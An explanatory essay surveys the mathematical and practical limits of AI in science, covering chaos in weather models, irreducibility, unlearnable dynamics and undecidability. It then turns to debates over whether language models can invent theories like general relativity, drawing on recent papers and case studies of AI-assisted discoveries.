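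Most AI weather models don't show the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested Pangu-Weather, which has four networks with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, but with one-hour steps, the errors grew much faster and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour network has to run 24 times as often, so its own mistakes may explain some of the difference, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere.

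In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report that newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. They used a single starting date. At the small scale they examined most closely, the errors in three of the four models had already levelled off at the start, so the clearest evidence comes from the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS.

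A model that leaves out the butterfly effect can forecast better because it learns the average influence of small processes without tracking them. The real atmosphere is still just as sensitive to small disturbances, so we can't use slow error growth in the model to determine how far ahead the weather is predictable.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit more directly. They took GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, and adjusted its starting states until its forecasts matched the actual weather over the next 32 days. The forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

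Some of the adjustment probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. Starting states tuned over 14 days cut Pangu-Weather's error at day four by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The result is evidence that the two-week figure may be too low, but nobody can yet use the method to make a forecast, because finding the right starting state requires knowing the coming weather.

### Systems without a shortcut

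Some systems are hard to predict even when we know their starting state and rules exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than working through every step. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and change by a fixed rule.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match. If the starting row contains a single 1, the row after 2^k steps contains just two 1s, each 2^k cells from the centre. We can therefore write down the row after 1,048,576 (2^20) steps without calculating any of the rows in between.

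Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. If a cell or its right neighbour is 1, the cell's new value is the opposite of its left neighbour's. Otherwise, it is the same as its left neighbour's. Starting from a single 1, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, each centred below the last. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and looks random from then on. The obvious way to find its millionth entry is to calculate about a trillion cells. Nobody had proved whether there is a substantially faster way when Wolfram offered a prize in 2019 for settling the question.

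In his essay "Can AI Solve Science?" (2024), Wolfram argues that AI can't get around irreducibility because a neural network is itself a computation, so it can't skip steps that no computation can skip. Indeed, the language models that Finzi and colleagues trained on rule 30 made no progress.

However, irreducible systems can still have predictable features, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. Every row of rule 30 from the third onwards begins 1, 1, 0, so we know how row one million starts. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks, ignored some of the detail, and found simpler rules that correctly described the blocks for 240 of the 256 automata of this type. The 240 include rule 110, which can carry out any computation and so has no general shortcut. They found no simpler rule for the other 16, which include rule 30.

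Science often works by finding descriptions of this kind. Nobody can track every molecule in a balloon, but the pressure follows a simple law. Wolfram's argument rules out a shortcut that predicts every detail of every system, but the value of AI to science depends on how many useful pockets of reducibility there are and how easily it can find them. An irreducible process may also be quick to simulate. A computer can simulate ten days of weather in a few hours, which is fast enough to be useful even if it skips no steps.

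### Unlearnable from any amount of data

If the rules are unknown, a scientist has to infer them from observations. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) prove that for some classes of system, no algorithm can reliably learn certain long-term features, however much data it has. Their paper, *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

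Let F be the unknown rule that takes each state x of a system to the next. Let g be any quantity that we can measure from a state, such as a temperature. The Koopman operator, K, gives the value that the quantity will have one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

For some quantities, each step multiplies the value by the same number λ. The quantity halves at each step if λ is 1/2, and it changes sign if λ is −1, so that it repeats every two steps. The spectrum, which describes the system's rhythms and rates of decay, is the set of all such multipliers, including those that no quantity follows exactly but some quantities follow as closely as we like.

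An algorithm receives pairs of states, each consisting of a state and the one that follows it. In outline, an adversary can defeat it like this:

1. Start with a system that has spectrum A, and let the algorithm collect data until its answer is close to A.
2. The algorithm has seen only finitely many pairs. Change the system somewhere it hasn't looked, so that the spectrum becomes B.
3. Let the algorithm continue until its answer is close to B, then make another change that brings the spectrum back towards A.
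4. Repeat this forever, making the changes small enough to leave a single well-defined system at the end.

That final system agrees with all the data, but the algorithm's answers never converge. Colbrook and colleagues construct such systems within two ordinary-looking classes: continuous, reversible motions of a disc that preserve area, and smooth, reversible maps of a line segment. An algorithm that makes random choices can't guarantee more than a 50% chance of success on every system in either class. This limit applies to the hardest systems and doesn't imply that learning fails half the time in general.

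Knowing more about the system in advance makes the problem easier.

| What we know in advance | Limits needed |
|---|---|
| The system preserves volume, and we have a bound on how far one step can separate nearby states | 1 |
| Only one of those two facts | 2 |
| Only that the rule is continuous | 3 |

When a problem needs only one limit, a single algorithm gets closer to the right answer as the data grow, and Colbrook and colleagues' version also gives error bounds. When a problem needs two, the algorithm might need unlimited data about a fixed set of measured quantities before moving on to a larger set. No general rule determines how much data is enough for each set, so nobody can safely increase the amount of data and the number of quantities together.

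The theorems are about learning the spectrum of every system in a class. A method can forecast one particular system well without doing that. Colbrook and colleagues applied their method to satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 onwards. It trained on a laptop in less than a second, and it predicted where there would be open water more than a month ahead better than both a leading neural network and a leading physics-based model.

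The University of Cambridge suggested in a news article that the work might also explain why chatbots drift or hallucinate. The paper makes this comparison only tentatively, and its theorems aren't about language models.

### Answers that exist but no algorithm can reach

Sometimes we can prove that a good answer exists and also that no algorithm can find it. Suppose a program has to choose the shorter of two roads and can measure each to any number of decimal places, but never exactly. If the roads are the same length, either answer is acceptable, so the program must eventually stop measuring and choose one. But it could have gotten the same measurements if the other road were shorter by an amount too small to detect, and then its choice would be wrong. So no program can always stop with a right answer, even though one always exists.

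In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved a limit on neural networks that reconstruct an image or signal from incomplete measurements. For some classes of problem, accurate and stable networks exist, but no training algorithm can reliably produce one. A network is stable if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. In a University of Cambridge article, Hansen compared this limit to Turing's discovery that some problems cannot be solved with any amount of computing power.

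The impossibility depends on how much accuracy we ask for. In one class of problems, no algorithm can produce a network accurate to five digits with a probability above one half. One algorithm can achieve four digits, but it may need an arbitrarily large amount of data. Another can achieve three digits from a small, fixed number of examples.

Instability still matters in practice. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) warn in *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* that it affects AI for medical diagnosis and seems to occur even on problems where older methods are stable. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for simple classification tasks, training a network of a fixed design produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though a better network exists. These theorems are a reason to test networks for stability and to use methods with guarantees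 where available.

One undecidable problem in physics is whether a material has a spectral gap, a difference in energy between its lowest-energy state and the next one up. The gap affects much of the material's behaviour at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can use a description of how a theoretical material's particles interact to determine in every case whether the material has a gap.

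The original proof covers flat sheets of particles, and a later one covers chains. Both use interactions that make the material's lowest-energy state record a run of a computer program. In the chain, the energy gap above that state disappears if the program stops and remains if it runs forever. A general method for determining whether a material has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

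This applies to materials of unlimited size. A computer could in principle calculate the gap of any finite chain, but the result might change once the chain is long enough to record the program stopping. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that adding one particular interaction to these chains, however weak, makes the question decidable, because only a limited number of lengths then need checking. Other small changes may leave it undecidable, and it is unclear whether a similarly small change would make the question decidable for the sheets. Physicists can measure the gap of a real sample in the laboratory without a method that works for every imaginable one.

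### Patterns that appear in any large data set

Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo argued in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017) that any sufficiently large data set must contain regularities that come only from its size. They were replying to the journalist Chris Anderson, who suggested in 2008 that with enough data, correlations could replace scientific theories.

Van der Waerden's theorem shows that any long enough record must contain certain patterns. If you record whether each of nine days is wet or dry, there will always be three equally spaced days of the same type, such as days 2, 5 and 8. Eight days aren't enough, because the sequence wet, wet, dry, dry, wet, wet, dry, dry has no such trio. With 35 days there must be four equally spaced days of the same type, and longer records guarantee longer patterns. The same is true of coin tosses, so we can't learn anything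 from these patterns about what causes the weather.

Calude and Longo are right that finding a pattern isn't enough. But a pattern that must exist somewhere in the old data may not continue in new data, so researchers can test it. Suppose they compare a disease with a million unrelated measurements, each with a one in 1,000 chance of looking relevant by luck. About 1,000 will look relevant. If the researchers check those on a new group of patients, about one will pass again, and a third group will probably eliminate it, whereas a strong, genuine connection should pass every time.

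Machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data for a final test. The test works only if the held-out data played no part in choosing the pattern being tested. If a team tries thousands of models on the same test and reports the best, that model's score can be partly due to luck.

### When rival causes fit equally well

A correlation can hold in every new sample without showing what causes it. Suppose a survey asks people whether they drink coffee and whether they sleep badly, and finds that 40% do both, 40% do neither, 10% only drink coffee and 10% only sleep badly. Coffee might cause bad sleep, tired people might turn to coffee, or night shifts, which the survey didn't ask about, might cause both. Each explanation can produce exactly these percentages, so asking more people the same two questions wouldn't show which is right.

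The table shows the share of people who would sleep badly under each theory in an experiment where researchers decided who drank coffee.

| Theory | Everyone drinks coffee | Nobody drinks coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee causes bad sleep | 80% | 20% |
| Bad sleep leads to coffee | 50% | 50% |
| Night shifts cause both | 50% | 50% |

This experiment separates the first theory from the other two. To tell the other two apart, the researchers could help people sleep better and see whether they drank less coffee.

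Sometimes other knowledge helps researchers choose between the theories. For example, if people always start drinking coffee before their sleep gets worse, the second theory looks less likely. Researchers can also look for natural experiments, such as a shop closure that suddenly cuts off a town's coffee. But they have to justify the extra assumptions with something other than the original survey. This requirement applies equally to people and AI. A language model has more than passive observations to draw on, because its training text includes the results of many experiments, but it can't use the results of experiments that nobody has done.

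### Why natural proteins turned out to be predictable

Protein folding shows that a problem can be intractable in general even though AI can solve the cases that matter. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In a standard simplified model, each amino acid sits on a point of a grid and either avoids water or doesn't. The best fold has the most contacts between water-avoiding amino acids. A chain of 100 amino acids can lie on a three-dimensional grid in more than 10⁶⁶ ways.

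In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every chain would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of other difficult problems, including the shortest-route problem. If P ≠ NP, no such method exists.

Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. This is consistent with Berger and Leighton's theorem because the theorem concerns every possible chain, whereas evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, often within seconds. A chain whose best fold is very hard to compute might never reach that fold in a cell either.

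The sequences of natural proteins also contain clues to their shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other across related species. AlphaFold used these patterns, along with about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have no single stable shape to predict.

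The theorem still means that a method that works on natural proteins may fail on some invented sequences. Chaos is a different kind of limit because it affects the actual atmosphere on ordinary days, so AlphaFold's success is no reason to expect reliable forecasts of next year's daily weather.

### Where experiments set the pace

Some observations take a long time no matter how good the theory or the computer is. Some physics theories predict that protons eventually decay. If their average lifetime is 10³⁴ years, a tank containing 22,500 tonnes of water would produce about one decay every 16 months. Better software might recognise these decays more reliably, but more of them would occur only in a larger tank or over a longer time.

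AI can help more with choosing which experiments to do. Suppose 1,000 theories all fit the existing data, and each experiment has two possible outcomes. Testing the theories one at a time could take 999 experiments. If a well-chosen experiment can always rule out half of the remaining theories, ten are enough. Nine can't guarantee an answer, because they have only 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of outcomes. An AI system that chose perfectly could avoid almost 99% of the experiments. But if each experiment took a year and its design depended on the previous result, finding the right theory could still take ten years.

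## Can current AI systems invent new scientific theories?

An AI system can pick the best experiment for choosing between rival theories only after somebody has thought of the theories. Some critics argue that current models can't think of new theories themselves. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks whether an AI with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, his theory of gravity. Zahavy answers that current language models could not have.

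### Induction, deduction and the jump

Zahavy uses a classification from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose the rule is that a leaking pipe makes the ceiling below it damp.

- Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result: this pipe is leaking, so the ceiling will be damp.
- Induction goes from cases and results to a rule: ceilings below leaking pipes keep turning out damp, so leaks cause damp.
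- Abduction goes from a surprising result to something that would explain it: the ceiling is damp, so perhaps a pipe is leaking.

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Abduction infers an explanation that may be wrong, but it can also propose a new rule, and Zahavy thinks new theories begin this way. Einstein described it as a jump from experience to axioms. Zahavy believes language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but calls them "structurally incapable" of the jump.

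Zahavy's evidence is the history of general relativity. When Einstein started work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement. The known exception was Mercury, whose orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted, or one 30,000th of a full circle. Astronomers had blamed an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, so he concludes that induction could not have produced the new theory. Deduction couldn't have either, because the new axioms didn't follow from the old ones.

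Zahavy credits an imagined experience instead. In it, a physicist stands in a closed lift in deep space while something pulls the lift upwards at a steadily increasing speed. If she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor rises to meet them both at the same moment, so they seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity in a vacuum. Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are the same thing within a small region, an idea called the equivalence principle. A beam of light that crosses the accelerating lift hits the far wall slightly lower than it would if the lift were still, because the lift rises while the light is crossing, so gravity must bend light too.

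Zahavy thinks Einstein could make this jump because he knew what falling feels like, whereas a language model has only what people have written about it. He proposes using a world model that simulates physical surroundings. A video generator may show an apple falling just because apples usually fall in its training videos, so he wants simulations in which an AI can intervene, for example by cutting the lift's cable. He sees Genie, a DeepMind system that responds to a user's actions, as a step towards this.

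### Has anyone proved that models can't jump?

The machine-learning conference ICML accepted Zahavy's paper in 2026 as a *Position* paper, a category for papers that argue for a view. The paper contains no theorem, so its "structurally incapable" conclusion rests on one historical case and a theory of how Einstein thought.

Before general relativity, physicists had few prediction errors to work with, but they had other clues. In Newton's theory, one kind of mass determines how strongly gravity pulls an object and another determines how hard the object is to push. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to about one part in a billion, and nobody knew why. Newton's gravity also acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Zahavy accepts that a modern AI could find such conflicts, much as it finds bugs in code, but doubts that it would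 find the right way to resolve them.

Zahavy also accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from two to five examples, requires an abductive leap. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). By Zahavy's own account, models can therefore do at least some abduction. His remaining claim is that they can't do the kind that starts from an imagined physical experience.

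*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that, under the assumptions Kalai and Vempala used to study hallucination, no learning algorithm can discover a true statement that is missing from its data. Those assumptions suit arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but laws of nature are more orderly. The paper adds a small "frontier" of plausible conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and derives a limit on how much a model can discover for each false conjecture it produces. If one frontier conjecture in 100 were true and a model couldn't distinguish it from the others, it would produce 99 false ones for every discovery. That could still be worthwhile if checking them took little work.

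Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested part of Zahavy's claim experimentally. In their simplest puzzle, one object goes into a hidden set and one comes out, and the model has to say what the set contains. The natural answer is a single object. The researchers then add the conditions that the set has at most three objects and that an operation on it leaves the incoming object alone, changes something else, and undoes itself when repeated. The operation must therefore swap two other objects, so the set has exactly three.

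Three leading models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. They could abandon their usual answer and invent objects that the data didn't mention. Two older open models that answered without reasoning first nearly always broke one of the rules. However, Shi and colleagues supplied the conditions and the form of the answer. A program that tries every possibility can also solve the smaller puzzles in about two seconds. Einstein had to decide for himself which conditions a new theory should meet, and Shi and colleagues say their test doesn't measure this part of the jump.

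### Does a jump require a body?

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) points out that Max Planck's work in 1900 fits poorly with Zahavy's explanation. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this by assuming that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. He arrived at this assumption through mathematics, without imagining what anything felt like.

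Balani and Panda also think that language models can't make such jumps, but for a different reason. They propose that a system will invent a new axiom only if it faces a growing penalty for being wrong, as Planck did when existing theory predicted an infinite value, but a transformer uses about the same energy to produce a false token as a true one. They cite an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 100% accurate on familiar physics tasks but only 17% accurate on unfamiliar ones, while the uncertainty in its predicted tokens hardly changed.

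That result is a reason to distrust the model's confidence, but it doesn't show that the model can't revise a theory. Balani and Panda haven't tested whether adding such a penalty would help. An agent that keeps working until its answer passes a test already uses more energy the longer it is wrong, so some existing systems may come close to meeting Balani and Panda's requirement.

Their history is also doubtful. Planck found his radiation formula by induction in October 1900, fitting it to new measurements, and then spent about two months looking for a theory that would explain it. The new assumption came from that search. The equation E = hν is so short that a program listing simple formulas would soon print it, but the difficulty was in seeing why it deserved attention.

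Balani and Panda also describe a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as a force carried by a massless particle, and deduced most of the result. Einstein couldn't have done this because quantum field theory didn't exist yet. So a step that requires a jump for one person may be a deduction for someone who knows more, and a language model is trained on material from far more fields than any physicist knows.

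Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, offers a possible counterexample involving one kind of discovery, recognizing that two ideas from different fields are the same. He gave a model a diagram from a theory of the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the theory's central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map matter from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the equivalence. Farmer chose the diagram, and he doesn't present a single episode as evidence of general ability. One episode would be enough to refute the claim that models cannot make such discoveries, if the connection was new to the model. That is hard to confirm, since its training data may have included both fields and perhaps a discussion of the link.

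### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy also cites an experiment in which a model had plenty of data and still missed the law behind them. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It learnt to predict the planets' movements very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to state the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to

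m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. 张 reports that the model instead produced different laws of gravity for different planetary systems, each wrong in its own way.

A model can predict a planet's orbit well without using the concept of force. The orbit is an ellipse, so the model only needs to fit an ellipse to the planet's earlier positions and continue along it. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Newton's law also covers falling apples, tides and the paths of spacecraft, but a model trained only to predict orbits gets no reward for covering them.

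The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* notes that the main model had only 109 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as the largest language models. The team also tested well-known language models, and they didn't recover the law from the data either, although their training data certainly described it. Making models larger may therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

Changing the model's inductive bias may work better. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that a similar transformer could learn Newtonian forces after three changes. They had it predict positions as continuous numbers, added noise during training, and limited its input to the most recent part of each path. The last change made it hard to fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, so the model had to learn how each moment leads to the next. So the original failure was not a fixed limit on transformers.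 But Liu's team knew Newton's law when they chose the changes, and a scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that help.

### Training a model on the past

General relativity can't fairly test whether leading models can invent a theory, because it appears thousands of times in their training data. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test for artificial general intelligence in which a model would be trained only on what people knew up to 1911, to see whether it could come up with general relativity.

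The choice of year matters because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to argue that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything in print by the end of 1911 could have learned the step that Zahavy considers crucial from its training data. It would still need to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations. Finding the equations took Einstein years, partly because he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close in 1913 but rejected the right approach by mistake. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly find the equations if it started with Einstein's assumptions.

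虎嗅's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version of the test, in which a model with a training cut-off of 1901 would have to come up with special relativity. The article predicts that the model would fail because it would take its standards of what is reasonable from old texts, and so would never question absolute time. But those texts also contain doubts about absolute time. Ernst Mach criticised it in 1883, and in 1898 Henri Poincaré questioned whether it means anything to say that two distant events happen at the same moment.

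Several teams have trained models on old text, but according to 张, *Nature* reported in September 2026 that these models remain far from an Einstein-style breakthrough. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described observations to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in quanta, but Newton had already proposed that light consists of particles, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Hla also gave it the lift thought experiment, which already contains much of the conceptual leap the model would need to make. In most attempts, it produced plausible period language without any grasp of the physics.

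These models have more basic weaknesses. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM and compared it with other models on school science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla's model) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
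| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (a modern model) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The questions use modern language, which puts the historical models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing on school science was unlikely to derive relativity, and we can learn almost nothing about larger models from its failure.

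Making a much larger historical model is difficult because there isn't enough old text. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, whereas Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3.1 model. At 20 tokens per parameter, their collection would suit a model with 2.7 billion parameters, or about 11 billion if it were trained on all the text four times. Training TypewriterLM took roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations, about one fiftieth as many as GPT-3 in 2020. Papers from the Royal Society made up only 0.13% of the text. The collection is also in English, while Einstein published in German.

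Adding more recent text makes it harder to keep later knowledge out of a model's training data. Talkie-1930, which Nick Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens, can name the US president in 1936. Zhang reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. Later text can get in because libraries record some dates wrongly and a scanned book may contain a modern introduction or catalogue note. If a model trained on such data produced relativity, nobody could be sure that it hadn't learned the theory from its training text.

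Luo and colleagues took unusual care to keep later text out of TypewriterLM's training data. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and when they trained the model to follow instructions, they built its example answers almost entirely from words in documents written before 1913. Descriptions of historical events after 1913 were harder for TypewriterLM to predict than descriptions of earlier ones, as expected if it had not learned about the later events. Neither this check nor the school science questions required the model to propose a theory, so neither directly tests whether it could invent new physics.

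Models trained only on historical text also write less well than modern ones. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could answer questions as people would have between 1831 and 1930. The historical models did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers. They could not compete with commercial models at writing their own answers, which a model must do to propose a theory.

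Researchers could instead invent a universe with different laws and ask a leading model to work them out from observations. The model couldn't have read the answer, and it would keep all its skill in mathematics and reasoning. But the universe's designers would also decide what to measure and which facts are relevant, and making those decisions was much of the problem in 1911.

### Who decides what counts as a discovery?

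Deciding what is relevant is central to the sociologist Harry Collins's case against AI scientists. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), he argued that frontier science depends on belonging to a community that creates new language for unforeseen problems.

Collins accepts that AI can make discoveries in what he calls closed spaces, such as games, mathematical problems and protein folding, where people have already agreed on the data or the rules. To show how other discoveries differ, he uses the example of BACON, a 1980s program whose supporters said it had rediscovered Kepler's laws. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, but Kepler had to work from raw observations and decide what to treat as data and what as noise.

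He locates human intelligence in groups rather than in individual brains. No single person controls the English language, for example, and people learn it by living among others who speak it. Scientists learn the language of their speciality in a similar way. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) discusses gravitational-wave physicists who explained in 2014 how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper. Judgements like this depend partly on conversations that nobody writes down, so a model can't learn them all from published text.

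Models do lack this knowledge, but that isn't a mathematical limit. A laboratory could record its meetings, and scientists already discuss their unpublished work with AI systems. In 1905, Einstein was working at a patent office rather than a university and learnt much of what he needed from journals, although he had a physics degree and friends to argue with.

Collins's claim about language also combines two abilities. Any model can make up a term and define it, but the term becomes part of science only if other people find it useful, which no individual can bring about alone. If an AI system wrote down a correct theory and physicists adopted it ten years later, it would be strange to say the system had contributed nothing until then. But physicists have limited time to read, so a system that produces a thousand theories and can't tell which deserve their attention has done only part of a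 scientist's job.

### What scientists think of AI's ideas

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) provides some evidence on that judgement. Researchers had language models generate ideas from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then invited the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate the ideas based on their own work. The 6,749 scientists who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings, judging how new and feasible each idea was, how likely it was to be true, and whether they would want to adopt it.

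Models that answered without reasoning tended to produce similar ideas, which Evans calls a "hivemind". Reasoning models explored a wider range. No model proposed a null hypothesis unless asked, while people did so more freely. A null hypothesis is the claim that an effect or difference doesn't exist, for example that a drug works no better than a placebo. Such ideas can be very important. In the late 19th century, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for changes in the speed of light as the Earth moved through space and found none, which special relativity later explained.

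Models seem to omit null hypotheses by default rather than from inability, since anyone can ask a model for one. The omission is harmful if nobody notices it. Evans also analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that after ChatGPT's release, claims of no effect became much rarer and the range of ideas narrowed. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots were the cause.

The ratings measure originality imperfectly. Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth above novelty, so they might have marked down a revolutionary proposal whoever proposed it. People who answer a survey about AI may also differ from those who ignore it. An idea derived from one recent paper usually extends existing research, so the survey can't measure whether models can replace a whole theory.

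Automatic judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, which is a problem for any system that generates thousands of hypotheses and relies on another model to choose among them. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the best existing models, so AI can learn some scientific taste from people, though it would also learn their dislike of unfamiliar ideas.

### Discoveries in physics and biology

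AI systems have contributed to new results in the natural sciences. In February 2026, a team that included the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger published a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had generally assumed that the simplest contribution to one type of gluon interaction was zero, but the team found that it isn't zero under certain conditions. The physicists worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand and got increasingly complicated formulas. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model took about 12 hours to produce a proof, which the physicists checked. For a second paper, they gave a model the first paper and had it derive a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

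In Peirce's terms, the models used induction to get from examples to a general formula, then deduction to prove it. The physicists chose the problem and suspected that the accepted answer was incomplete. The result was new, but it belongs to a theory that physicists have used for decades.

The same month, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next mixtures. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%. People had set the goal, built the laboratory and prepared the materials. Each round also gave GPT-5 a number to improve, and Zahavy stresses that Einstein had nothing like this to guide him.

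A case from 2025 comes closer to abduction. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before they published the answer, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it gave their explanation as its top hypothesis. The scientists had identified the puzzle and already confirmed the answer by experiment. A paper they published in 2023 also contained an important part of the answer, so the system may have had to infer less than first reports implied.

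Outsiders often can't tell how much credit the AI deserves for a discovery. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that claims about language models deriving new science are not properly scientific, because nobody can refute them. Companies don't let others search their training data to see whether an idea is new, they keep changing their models, and they leave out the conversations in which a person may have supplied the main insight. This argument goes too far for cases where the researchers describe who did what, as Strominger's team did. The paper also points to missing data on failed attempts, the same problem that Ursula Martin raised about OpenAI's work on Erdős problems.
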